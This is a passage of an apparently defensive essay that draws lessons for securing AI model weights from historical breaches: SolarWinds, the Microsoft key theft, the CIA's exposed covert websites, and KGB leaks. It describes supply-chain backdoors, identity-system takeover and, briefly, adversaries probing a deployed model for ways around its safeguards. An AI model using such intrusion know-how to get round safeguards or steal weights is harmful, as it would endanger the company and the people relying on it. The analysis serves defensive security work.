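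If an outside firm does a company's vetting, the firm's copy of the records needs protection as well as the company's own. Tripwire lists two breaches that investigators discovered at KeyPoint in 2014, and the second led OPM to write to more than 48,000 federal employees. USIS, another firm that ran background checks, found in 2014 that intruders had been in its network since December 2013. According to Nextgov's *Timeline* (2015), a consultant hired by USIS said the firm's security "met or exceeded" what its government customers required. If that is true, the requirements were too weak. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House committee, refused to support the 2016 report largely because he thought it neglected contractors, and the way X2 got in supports his complaint.

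Ordinary business records can also serve as dependent data. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that a calendar shows when executives travel and a chat thread shows who makes decisions. It argues that China can combine these records with data from OPM and other large breaches to find vulnerable people inside a company. The author's firm sells secure communications, and the article cites no case in which anyone used OPM's files against an AI company's staff.

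The method would work, however, on any AI researcher or security engineer who once applied for a clearance through OPM. That person's records were stolen in 2014, and no employer can get them back. A company therefore has to assume that a capable state already knows a good deal about some of the people near its weights. Measures such as the two-person rule help because they can still work after the state has found someone willing to help it.

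## Trusted software as the way in: SolarWinds

The intruder who copied OPM's background files logged in with a contractor's credentials. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, instead hid a backdoor in a supplier's software product. Thousands of organisations already used the product, and they installed the backdoor themselves.

This is a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker gets in by tampering with a product or service that the target trusts. An organisation can't read all the software it runs, so it checks that each update carries the digital signature of an approved supplier. The signature shows that the file came from the supplier and wasn't altered on the way, but not that it was safe when the supplier signed it. Customers who accept whatever a supplier signs are therefore exposed to any break-in at that supplier.

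### Nearly two years inside the supplier

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors networks and manages their devices. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives most of the dates of the attack. New York's financial regulator worked out when the attackers tested their method and when they inserted the backdoor, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*.

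| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| As early as January 2019 | The attackers enter SolarWinds' network |
| Around September 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | They insert the backdoor |
| Late March to early June 2020 | SolarWinds offers the tampered updates to customers |
| November 2020 | A security company finds the first evidence |
| 13 December 2020 | SolarWinds acknowledges the tampering |

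The attackers had access to customers' networks for less time than they had access to SolarWinds. Wired reported that they had been in victims' networks for four to nine months, according to Slashdot's *The DOJ Detected the SolarWinds Hack 6 Months Earlier Than First Disclosed*. Nevo's figure in the 80,000 Hours interview, about 14 months, is too long for anyone infected through Orion, because the first tampered update went out less than nine months before SolarWinds disclosed the attack.

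### From 18,000 recipients to about 100 targets

In December 2020 SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that about 33,000 customers used Orion. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a version with the malicious code.

Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks, which made it harder to connect any odd behaviour with the update. It then collected information about the computer and sent it to a server the attackers controlled. They used this information to choose which victims to pursue, and left most alone. They installed more malicious software on the systems of the others, and Nevo said a person directed each of these intrusions by hand.

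Being selective also made the attackers harder to catch, since every network they explored gave someone another chance to notice them. If each victim independently had a 1 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 63 percent with 100 victims and close to 100 percent with 18,000. When one victim did notice, the attackers' method became public and every other victim could look for it. A state that wanted a single AI company's weights could use the backdoor at that company alone, leaving no other victim to raise the alarm.

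Inside a chosen network, the attackers targeted the identity system, which checks who users are and issues the credentials that other systems accept. An intruder who controls it can look like an employee opening his own email. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, called it the part of a network that is "the hardest to clean up."

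The government ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion. That closed the attackers' first way in, but they may still have been able to use accounts and credentials they had acquired since. In January 2022, GAO warned that the attackers might still have undiscovered access.

### What the agencies lost

Neuberger counted nine compromised federal agencies in February 2021 but did not name them. Agencies and news organisations have identified several:

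- **Justice.** The attackers got into the department's Microsoft email system and potentially into about 3 percent of its mailboxes, according to the Department of Justice.
- **Homeland Security.** They read the emails of high-level officials, according to Fortune's *SolarWinds hackers access high level Homeland Security emails* (2021).
- **Treasury, Commerce, State and the National Nuclear Security Administration.** Inside Defense's *U.S. intel agencies say SolarWinds hack 'likely Russian in origin'* relayed reports that the attack had affected their networks. The last of these is part of the Energy Department.

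Neuberger said any file or email on a compromised network was likely to have been compromised too. That is a sensible assumption for planning a response, but it doesn't show what the attackers copied. Nevo thought they had taken a great deal. He added that governments often keep what they lost secret, while companies tend to play down their losses.

Some agencies could not have given a full account even in private. GAO collected reports from 23 large civilian agencies, and six of them lacked the records to determine effectively what had happened on their networks. Fourteen said they had seen no unusual activity, but only eleven of the 23 reported having adequate records, so at least three of the fourteen had not shown that they would have noticed any. Some of these may never have installed a tampered version and so had nothing to find.

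### Why the victim counts differ

Neuberger also counted about 100 compromised companies. Nevo's figure was more than 200 organisations. The Verge's *White House now says 100 companies hit by SolarWinds hack* noted that earlier reports had put the number of agencies and businesses at 250.

The figures differ partly because they cover different groups of victims. Neuberger counted US federal agencies and private companies, while Nevo's list also included NATO, the European Parliament and parts of the British government. According to Fortune (2020), Florida reported that the attackers had apparently infiltrated its health care agency, which Neuberger's total would also exclude because it is a state agency.

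Nevo attributed all of his 200 to the Orion backdoor, but neither SolarWinds' estimate nor the government's supports that. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had actually compromised fewer than 100 of its customers. The Record's *Cyber Command* put the total at "hundreds" of organisations, but for a campaign in which Orion was one of several ways in. Nevo's figure makes more sense as a count of the whole campaign, or as an early estimate that investigators later reduced.

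The figure of nine agencies has held up better. The FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued on 5 January, said investigators had found fewer than ten. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, doubted that they could be certain so soon, according to PBS's *Hack of federal agencies likely Russian in origin, say security agencies*. A year later, GAO still gave the number as nine, but because records are missing, that number is best read as a minimum.

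### Who noticed and who did not

FireEye, a private security company, raised the alarm after discovering a breach of its own network. It announced the breach five days before SolarWinds acknowledged the tampering.

The government's own monitoring had missed the attack. Neuberger said this was because the attackers had operated from inside the United States, where intelligence agencies have little view of private networks, and because "a culture and authorities" limited what defenders could see even on federal networks.

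In late May 2020, the Justice Department noticed unusual traffic between a server running a trial version of Orion and an unfamiliar outside system. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, on Schneier on Security, quotes Wired's account and concludes that the department ignored what it had found. Wired wrote, more mildly, that the scale and significance of the breach were not immediately apparent. On 24 December the department learned that the attackers had been in its email. It's unclear whether they got there from that server, but if the department had worked out the cause of the traffic in May, it might have exposed the whole campaign.

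FireEye's part in the case supports two different conclusions about AI companies. FireEye, a private security company, found an operation that a government with far greater resources had missed, but only after the SVR had got into FireEye itself. In a statement published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats, the committee's chair said that some of the technology companies among the victims had some of the best cybersecurity in the world. OPM's defences had been so poor that its breach was weak evidence about well-protected organisations. SolarWinds is better evidence that a state can get into those too, at least when their networks are connected to the internet.

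### How much "no evidence" is worth

Officials reported no compromise of classified networks. The Justice Department said it had "no indication that any classified systems were impacted". In December 2020, the Defense Department said it had detected no intrusions in any of its networks, classified or unclassified. Its senior information security officer, David McKeown, told senators in April 2021 that it had still seen no indication of compromise, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Not Compromised by SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Hacks, Official Says* (2021).

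Nevo and Wired both list the Defense Department among the victims. Dave Frederick, the executive director of US Cyber Command, said there was no evidence of a compromise, but "that doesn't mean we weren't exposed". He credited layers of defence with stopping the attackers from advancing beyond "the toehold they had", The Record reported. The disagreement may be about the word "compromise". If the department installed the tampered software but the attackers got no further, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a victim.

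Officials based these assurances on what they had found so far, and most spoke within four months of the discovery. In February Neuberger said investigators were still "in the beginning stages" of understanding the attack. The departments also had an interest in sounding reassuring, and the government might well have classified any evidence that someone had breached a classified network. But the two departments gave consistent accounts, one of them in answer to a senator's question, and no public evidence has contradicted them since. The assurances make it fairly likely that the attackers did not do in the classified networks what they did in the civilian ones, though they cannot rule out a smaller loss.

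The design of the backdoor gives a stronger reason to believe them. It had to contact a server on the internet before the attackers could give it instructions. On a network with no route to the internet, an administrator could have installed the tampered update and the attackers would never have known. Separation therefore protects against this kind of attack even when the malicious code gets in.

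The Pentagon's experience is limited evidence for separation, because its unclassified networks seem to have withstood the attack too. Frederick's layers of defence may have protected them. A different attack might also work without the internet, since an attacker could program malicious software in advance to copy files and wait for someone to carry them out. Separation also did not stop Manning, Snowden or Schulte, who were already inside.

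### The stolen Microsoft key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how a hacking group affiliated with China exploited inherited trust without sending its victims any software. The board was a US government body that brought together officials and private experts to investigate major incidents.

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to other systems. It signs the token with a secret key. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained one of these keys and could forge tokens.

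The key should have been of little use to Storm-0558. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing such keys after a major outage linked to its manual process for doing so, and it had no automatic warning that a key was too old. A separate flaw made its business email service accept tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on the service.

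The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. Its targets included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department could not have blocked the forged tokens, because Microsoft's system checked whether tokens were valid. But the department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June, about a month after the earliest known access. Microsoft typically kept the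 relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier.

This was much faster than the response to SolarWinds, in which the State Department was also a reported victim. The department could not inspect its supplier's systems, but it could watch its own data for signs that someone else was reading it. An AI company can also watch for unauthorized access to its weights, no matter who wrote the software that handles them.

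The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including one involving an insider and another involving a quantum computer, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the theft had happened. In September 2023 it had said that the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but it did not correct its statement until March 2024.

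Unlike stolen weights, a stolen key can be canceled, and Microsoft canceled this one within about two weeks of the State Department's call. Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to phishing to try to regain access.

The stolen emails came from a commercial service that staff could reach over the web. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, which shows how much is worth stealing outside a separated network. Like SolarWinds, this intrusion does not show that a state could get into one.

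### What a customer can find out about a supplier

Trusting a supplier's software would be less dangerous if customers could tell which suppliers were secure. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), an official said the administration wanted something for software companies like the hygiene grades that New York City makes restaurants display in their windows. In May 2021 an executive order required NIST to publish criteria for evaluating suppliers' security practices. Such criteria can expose a careless supplier, but meeting them doesn't guarantee security, since the CIA's DevLAN met every requirement that applied to it and was still breached.

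The courts have not settled what a supplier owes people who rely on its assurances. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of defrauding investors by failing to warn about poor cybersecurity, according to The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*. In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

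On 20 November 2025 the SEC instead dropped its remaining claims "with prejudice", meaning that it cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the commission was exercising its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication, but the SEC did not concede that its allegations were wrong, and they never went to trial.

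An AI company depends on a lot of outside software and can't verify most of it, but it has more control over what that software can do once installed. A tampered update could still get into a network built to the draft SL5 standard, but the network's isolation and its limit on outgoing data would make it hard for the attackers to control the malicious code or receive terabytes of weights. They would probably need an employee to carry the data out, as Williams did at Trenchant.

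## Secrets exposed by use: the CIA's covert communication websites

An agency can keep its files on a network that isn't connected to the internet, but it can't use that network to exchange messages with an informant in Tehran. The informant has to connect from inside Iran, over lines that the Iranian government can monitor. Because the agency can't isolate this channel from its adversary, the channel has to look ordinary every time someone uses it.

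Between about 2004 and 2013, the CIA communicated with many of its informants through channels disguised as websites. Iran and China reportedly found the system and used it to identify informants, some of whom they executed. The losses spread because the websites were so alike that anyone who found one could find the rest. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which the parts of a system tend to fail together because they share a weakness.

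### A search bar that took a password

Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian industrial engineer, contacted the CIA through its public website in 2007 and offered information about the nuclear site at Natanz. He told his story to the Reuters journalists Schectman and Sharafedin (2022). At a hotel in Dubai in August 2008, a CIA officer showed him Iraniangoals.com, a simple soccer news site in Persian. Typing a password into the site's search bar opened a hidden window where he could send information and receive instructions.

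A casual visitor might not notice the disguise, but anyone who right-clicked on the page to view its code could. Schectman and Sharafedin had two independent specialists examine an archived copy. In the code, the search bar was labeled "password", and the descriptions of hidden functions included the words "message" and "compose".

The CIA had taken one precaution against losing many informants at once. Two former officers said it assigned each site to a single informant, so that his capture would expose only his own site. This was a form of compartmentation, but it could work only if nobody could get from one site to the next, and the CIA left several trails between them:

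- many sites used similar code to load the messaging window;
- the CIA often bought hosting space in bulk, so many sites had consecutive IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet);
- the companies that had registered some of these blocks of addresses were apparently fictitious;
- some sites had similar names, such as Iraniangoals.com and Iraniangoalkicks.com.

One of the two specialists, Bill Marczak, worked at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. His team started from a single site and, using only public material such as old scans of the internet, identified 885 websites that it attributed to the CIA with high confidence. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022) says the sites were in at least 29 languages and aimed at no fewer than 36 countries. It concludes that "a motivated amateur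 sleuth" who knew one site could probably have mapped the network while it was online and traced it to the US government.

Reuters, in an investigation published the same day, reported more than 350 sites, which is consistent with Citizen Lab's count of 885. Citizen Lab withheld the full details of its method to avoid endangering anyone, so outsiders can't check all 885. But an independent researcher, Santilli, later found a few hundred likely sites by starting from the nine that Reuters had published, which supports the claim that the search needed no special access.

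Some made-up numbers show how much the shared design mattered. Suppose 885 sites are online and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered each year. If every site is different, the CIA can expect to lose about one a year. If discovering one exposes them all, the CIA has a 59 percent chance of losing the whole network within a year and a 99 percent chance within five.

The CIA never considered the sites safe enough for its most valuable informants, who received custom-made tools. According to three former officers, the mass-produced sites were for people it had not fully vetted or who had limited access to secrets. Spending less to protect a less important source is reasonable, but the saving was worth less than it appeared because it also put every other user of the system at risk.

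### Iran and China, 2009 to 2013

In 2009 Iran learned that the United States had discovered secrets about its nuclear programme, and it began hunting for informants. It used Google to identify the websites, according to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018), a summary of a Yahoo News investigation. Once Iranian intelligence knew about a site, it only had to watch who visited.

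Iranian agents seized Hosseini at Tehran's airport in late 2010, as he was leaving to meet his handlers in Bangkok. He chewed and swallowed a memory card containing secrets, but he said his interrogators seemed to know everything already. In May 2011 Iran announced that it had broken up a ring of 30 American spies, according to Protothema's *Dozens of US spies killed after Iran & China uncovered CIA messaging* (2018).

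The losses in China began in the last weeks of 2010 and continued until the end of 2012. The New York Times first reported them in May 2017, and the Taipei Times (2017) reprinted a shortened version of the article. By early 2011, senior CIA officers had realised that their sources in China were disappearing. But former officials told Reuters that the agency was not fully aware until 2013 that someone had compromised the website system. That was about four years after Iran's hunt began.

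The later counts for China come from Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) and from Yahoo News.

| Reported loss | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|
| China: at least 12 sources killed; 18 to 20 killed or imprisoned | Unnamed former officials, New York Times, 2017 |
| China: about 30 killed, including people close to the sources | Unnamed former officials, Foreign Policy, 2018; some gave higher numbers |
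| China: more than two dozen sources killed | Yahoo News, 2018 |
| Iran: a ring of 30 spies broken up | Iran's own announcement, 2011 |
| Iran: at least 20 informants possibly exposed, besides Hosseini | Analysis of the websites for Reuters, 2022 |

None of these figures is an official US count. The higher figures for China also aren't fully independent of each other, since the journalist Zach Dorfman worked on both reports. But they may still be compatible with the New York Times's figures. Foreign Policy's sources said China eventually killed everyone it had detained, so the 18 to 20 could all have died, and most of the difference could be people close to them.

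The figures for Iran are less reliable. Tehran had an obvious interest in claiming a large success, and the Iran Times noted that the Associated Press and The Washington Post followed up a report of captured spies in Iran and Lebanon but confirmed only the losses in Lebanon. There is no firm count of the dead. Dorfman recalled in *On Agent Compromise in the Field* that he and his Yahoo News colleague Jenna McLaughlin had found fewer deaths in Iran than in China, and that many informants in Iran were jailed instead.

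It is also unclear how many of Iran's arrests resulted from the websites. Reuters interviewed six Iranians who had served prison terms for spying, and only Hosseini said he had used one of the sites. Another said the CIA had told him to deliver information at a place in Turkey that it knew Iran was watching. Hosseini had discussed his work with the CIA on Google's chat service and met its officers seven times abroad, so Iran could have noticed him in other ways. The site's flaws make it the most likely explanation for his capture, but no Iranian record confirms this.

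### John Reidy's warning

John Reidy, a CIA contractor who identified potential sources and helped run existing ones, says he warned the agency years before these losses. He first noticed vulnerabilities in 2006, according to Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases*. *Appeal of John A. Reidy* (Reidy, 2014) describes sources who abruptly stopped communicating and reports that contradicted one another. Reidy and his supervisor told senior managers that someone had compromised several of their operations, and he sent at least 25 recommendations for limiting the damage.

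According to Reidy, the office in charge adopted none of the recommendations. He believed it did not want to admit that its officers and systems had failed. He also accused it of insisting that the most damaging findings go into restricted files that few people could read. Such restrictions protect informants, but if Reidy is right, they also kept the warning from people who might have acted on it.

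Reidy lost his position in January 2009 after the company employing him as a subcontractor declined to renew his contract. He blamed the office he had criticised, though he also had a contract dispute with the company. In 2010, government employees told him that the disaster he had predicted had happened. The following spring he showed his old documents to a woman who was joining a new task force on the losses. He wrote that she was shocked because people had believed until then that the problem was recent.

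By November 2011 Reidy was working for another contractor, Mantech. He told managers he intended to speak to the House Intelligence Committee, and within days Mantech fired him, saying that his ownership of a company was a conflict of interest. He testified to the committee nine days later. When he appealed in 2014 over his treatment, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies sent the case back to the CIA because the agency had not shown that it had completed its own investigation.

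This is only Reidy's account. The CIA removed the technical details from his appeal before it became public in 2015, so readers could not tell which system he meant. The National Security Archive (2018) credits the Yahoo News investigation with identifying the system. Reidy's best-known claim, that the compromise had reached "upwards of 70%" of operations, is second-hand, and he doesn't say which operations it covers. The Yahoo report gave nearly the same percentage, but both figures may come from the same source.

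If Reidy's account is broadly correct, the CIA had a specific warning almost two years before Iran arrested Hosseini. The agency left the decision to the office that depended on the system, much as Trenchant put Williams in charge of investigating his own thefts. Dorfman had not heard of anyone other than Reidy who suffered professional consequences for the failure.

### Lee, the communication system, or both

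Investigators disagreed about how China had found the CIA's sources. Some believed a traitor had named them, and others believed China had broken into the communication system. A joint CIA-FBI task force also considered careless spy work, and concluded that a "confluence and combination of events" had destroyed the network, a former official told Foreign Policy.

According to Foreign Policy, the CIA used a temporary system in China for new sources, who might turn out to be double agents, and a main system for sources it had vetted. The two shared some code, but the CIA meant to keep them separate so that losing the temporary system would not endanger people using the main one. When the FBI and NSA tested the temporary system, they found that someone with access to it could get into the main one. Former officials thought the flaw might have existed for only a few months.

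The CIA had first used the system in Middle Eastern war zones. China watched internet traffic much more closely, and some of the system's digital links led back to the CIA's own website. But nobody has explained publicly how China first got into the system. It may have used a double agent, seized an informant's computer or noticed an unusual pattern of traffic.

The suspected traitor was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007 and moved to Hong Kong. Chinese intelligence officers approached him in April 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. They offered him $100,000 in cash and promised to take care of him "for life". In May he began making large cash deposits, and he wrote a document containing secret information about CIA postings and an operation. He later admitted writing it in response to two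 Chinese requests, but said he had never handed it over.

Former officials told Foreign Policy that Lee could not have identified the lost sources because the CIA compartmented their names so strictly. But an official quoted in Axios' *China killed or imprisoned CIA sources to stop US spying* (2017) said that the suspect had access to informants' identities. The notebooks that the FBI found in Lee's hotel room in 2012 contained the names of eight sources he had recruited and handled himself, according to a prosecutor quoted in AP's *Ex-CIA officer gets 19 years in China spy conspiracy*. This partly reconciles the two claims, because Lee knew some names but probably far fewer than China found.

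Lee pleaded guilty in May 2019 to conspiring to deliver national defence information to China. The plea does not establish that he delivered any, and prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that he had, according to Boise State Public Radio (2019). They believed he had received more than $840,000 from Chinese intelligence and had probably told it everything he knew, but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of what he had passed on or proof of where the money came from.

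Judge T.S. Ellis sentenced Lee to 19 years in November 2019, saying, "I do think something of value changed hands. I just can't be certain." He could consider that likelihood because a fact at sentencing need only be more likely than not. Lee's lawyer said there was no evidence that any source named in the notebooks had been harmed. The US attorney replied that China could have used the names in ways the government would not see, but he did not connect Lee to any deaths. Prosecutors might have avoided that subject to protect secrets, so their silence does not rule out a connection.

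The communication system seems the better explanation for the scale of the losses in China. Iran was already hunting informants in 2009, before Chinese intelligence approached Lee, so the system may well have been vulnerable without his help. But Lee could have given China the first name, and China could then have seized that person's computer and used it to find the others. China could also have followed one informant to his meetings, which might explain why some of the people it caught were not active users of the system. The case therefore can't count simply as an insider's betrayal or a remote intrusion.

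### What a deployed model exposes

A company that sells access to an AI model also has to run it where adversaries can observe it, since a foreign intelligence service can open an account like any other customer. The service can study the model's answers, look for ways around its safeguards and train its own model on what it collects. Securing the weights does not prevent this. After the losses in China, CIA officers there went back to older methods, such as meeting sources in person. An AI company could likewise keep its most capable model for internal use, but it would give up the income from selling access to it.

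The comparison does not extend to the stored weights. Iran could identify an informant by seeing who visited a website, because the visit was the secret. A model can answer customers without its weights leaving the machines that store them. The CIA's two systems in China are a closer parallel. The CIA expected that an enemy might get hold of the temporary system, and the damage came from an unintended path from it to the main one. An AI company's public service needs some connection to the machines that store the weights, so a mistake in that connection could let an attacker use an ordinary account to reach them.

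Correlated failure also works differently for weights, because a thief needs only one copy of a model, whereas the CIA lost more with every informant China or Iran found. The greater danger for weights is that several defences around the same copy share a flaw. If each of RAND's eight layers for SL5 independently stopped half of all attempts, about one attempt in 256 would get through them all, but half would get through if the layers all failed in the same circumstances. Pairing encryption devices from different makers, as in the draft SL5 standard, reduces this risk for traffic between sites. A company that ran all eight layers on the same operating system might have much less protection than it thought.

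## Losses by Soviet and Russian services

The agencies in these cases have all been American, so conditions particular to the United States might explain their losses. It is an open society where a leaker can contact a reporter or leave the country. Its agencies have employed many contractors, including Snowden and Martin, and its courts can be fairly lenient. Pho, for example, received 66 months in prison. If these conditions explain the losses, services that control their staff more harshly should lose less, and a government could protect model weights much better by punishing thieves more severely.

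The Soviet KGB is a good test of this idea because it was both a foreign intelligence service and a secret police force, and officers who betrayed it risked execution.

### An archivist's notes

Vasili Mitrokhin joined Soviet foreign intelligence in 1948. He did badly abroad, and in 1956 the KGB moved him to the archives of its First Chief Directorate, which spied on other countries. The files there contradicted the propaganda he heard every day, and he came to hate the KGB. This account comes from *The Spy in the Archive* (Ericson, 2025), a CIA officer's pseudonymous review of Gordon Corera's book of the same name.

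In 1972 the directorate opened a new headquarters at Yasenevo, on the outskirts of Moscow. Mitrokhin got the job of cataloguing its 300,000 files and moving them there from the Lubyanka, the KGB's building in the city centre. The move lasted until 1982, according to the University of Cambridge's *Mitrokhin's handwritten copy of the KGB First Chief Directorate Lexicon* (2014). The job gave him a legitimate reason to handle almost any file. Snowden and Schulte later had a similar advantage as administrators, because people who maintain a store of secrets can often reach more of it than its users can.

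Mitrokhin made notes on small scraps of paper rather than stealing documents. He walked out with the notes in his shoes at first, and after a few months in his jacket pockets. Guards sometimes checked bags but did not search people's bodies, according to Spartacus Educational's *Vasili Mitrokhin*. Mitrokhin wrote the notes up at night and at weekends, and buried them at his country house. He told nobody, including his wife and son, and continued until he retired in 1984.

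If Mitrokhin carried notes out on 230 days a year for 12 years, he passed the guards about 2,800 times. With a one in 1,000 chance of discovery each time, he would have had about a 6 percent chance of never being caught. With a one in 10,000 chance, he would have had about a 76 percent chance. The guards probably had almost no chance of finding the notes, though he may just have been very lucky.

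Christopher Andrew, the historian who later worked with Mitrokhin, thought that Mitrokhin, if caught, might have faced a secret trial and "a bullet in the back of the head". But even the threat of execution may not deter someone who can see that nobody is watching. Ericson repeats Corera's stories about lax security at the Lubyanka, where a woman once wandered the halls looking for toys, having missed the department store next door. Another time, staff found a drunk asleep on a window sill and never worked out how he had got in.

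The KGB combined severe punishment with weak checks. Mitrokhin's success is good evidence that punishment can't replace searches at the exit, but it doesn't show how well a service that used both would have protected its secrets.

### The handover in 1992

Soviet control delayed the loss. Mitrokhin had no safe way to get his notes to the West, so he kept them for eight years after he retired. He could take samples abroad only after the Soviet Union broke up and security at the new borders weakened. In March 1992 he took a train to Riga, Latvia, and asked the US embassy there whether he could defect.

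The Americans turned Vasili Mitrokhin away. Shepherd Express' *The Spy in the Archives* says they dismissed him as "a nobody with nothing to sell". Ericson calls the CIA's decision "almost inexplicable", since the agency was then looking for a traitor in its own ranks, later identified as Aldrich Ames.

Mitrokhin then tried the British. *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000), by the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee, gives the official account. On 24 March he walked into the British embassy in a Baltic capital, and the staff invited him to come back. SpyTalk's *The KGB Clerk Who Kept the Receipts* identifies the city as Vilnius, Lithuania. On 9 April he met officers of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) and gave them more than 2,000 closely typed pages. He brought more in June, and later that year SIS smuggled him and his family out of Russia.

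The collection included ten typescript volumes on KGB operations in different parts of the world. The volume on the United States ran to 800 pages. The collection also included 107 exercise books and 27 envelopes of handwritten notes, and one envelope contained details of 645 KGB agents and contacts. Translating and processing the collection took until 1998.

Nothing public suggests that the KGB or its successor noticed the copying in the 20 years between Mitrokhin's first notes and his escape. The Russians may have learned of the loss from press leaks in the 1990s. By January 1999, British officials assumed that Russia's foreign intelligence service knew of British plans for a book based on the material.

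### What the notes exposed

The archive led to more than 3,500 counter-intelligence reports, which Britain shared with 36 countries, according to the government's response to the Intelligence and Security Committee. Judd (2025), in *Everyone who was anyone in Russia was spied on*, writes that the reports identified 1,000 KGB agents. The CIA called the archive "the biggest CI [counter-intelligence] bonanza of the postwar period". It helped the FBI investigate Robert Lipka, who had worked for the NSA, and George Trofimoff, a colonel in the US Army Reserve.

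The damage to current Russian operations was smaller than those figures suggest. The notes stopped in 1984, eight years before SIS received them, and many of the British leads concerned people who were dead or had already been prosecuted. The Security Service (MI5) sorted its investigations into four categories by importance and put most of the new British cases in the lowest two.

The best-known British case was Melita Norwood, a secretary at a metals research association who had passed on nuclear information in the 1940s. MI5 estimated that her information had saved the Soviet Union at most a few weeks of work. MI5 had more than 200 British leads to examine and lost track of her case for almost five years, which the committee called a serious failure. The value of stolen files is limited by the number of staff the recipient has to work through them.

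Some of the material Mitrokhin stole then leaked again, this time from foreign services that had received it. The committee knew of several such leaks, though the government said they did no damage.

The archive is hard for outsiders to check because it consists of one man's notes. British officials tested it against cases they already knew about. Its account of Norwood, for example, matched a conclusion MI5 had reached in 1966 with the help of decoded Soviet messages. In August 1999 she admitted to the BBC that she had worked for the KGB. Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the authenticity of the information "has been proved beyond doubt" (Hansard, 2000).

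In *The Papers of Vasiliy Mitrokhin (1922–2004)*, Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge says more cautiously that it cannot establish whether the information is true. The centre opened much of the archive to researchers in 2014, but they see typescripts that Mitrokhin selected and edited, while his original notes remain classified. The two positions are compatible because Blair's officials could compare the notes with secret files. The matches are strong evidence that Mitrokhin had read real KGB files, but they don't prove that he copied every detail correctly.

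### Vetrov's photographs

Soviet control did not stop secrets from reaching the West, even while the Soviet Union was intact. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French code-named "Farewell", passed on documents during that period. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) reports that he began working for French intelligence in 1981 and that he photographed and supplied 4,000 KGB documents. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him that summer.

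Unlike Mitrokhin, Vetrov had a contact in France's counterespionage service, a Frenchman named Prévost, who had once helped him hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials (Oleson, 2024). Even a state that watches its borders closely has to send some of its officers abroad, where they meet foreigners.

Vetrov's documents described the KGB's campaign to acquire Western technology, which US officials had suspected but had not been able to document. Photographs of original documents are also stronger evidence than handwritten notes.

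The documents partly support the idea that open societies lose more. *How the Secrets Moved East*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a French official who studied them noted that Soviet spies were getting their information largely from open sources. It adds that the Soviets were copying some weapons secrets before anyone had officially classified them. Openness clearly made Western research easier to collect. But collecting unprotected material doesn't show that a service can break into a guarded network, so this evidence does little to explain why the NSA and CIA lost material they had classified and tried to protect.

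### SyTech and the Vulkan files

Russia's services now use contractors too. On 13 July 2019, a hacking group called 0v1ru$ broke into SyTech, a Moscow company that did computer projects for the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency. Security Affairs reported that the group entered through the server that managed the company's user accounts and from there took over the rest of its systems. The hackers wanted the breach to be public, so they defaced SyTech's website and passed the stolen data to another group, Digital Revolution, which gave it to journalists almost immediately.

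The documents described at least 20 non-public projects, some dating back to 2009, according to ITPro's *Massive 7.5TB breach reveals secret Russian IT projects*. One project, Mentor, was for monitoring and searching emails on the servers of Russian organisations. Another, Nautilus-S, was an attempt to identify users of Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website by relaying traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. SyTech attempted this by running some of those computers itself.

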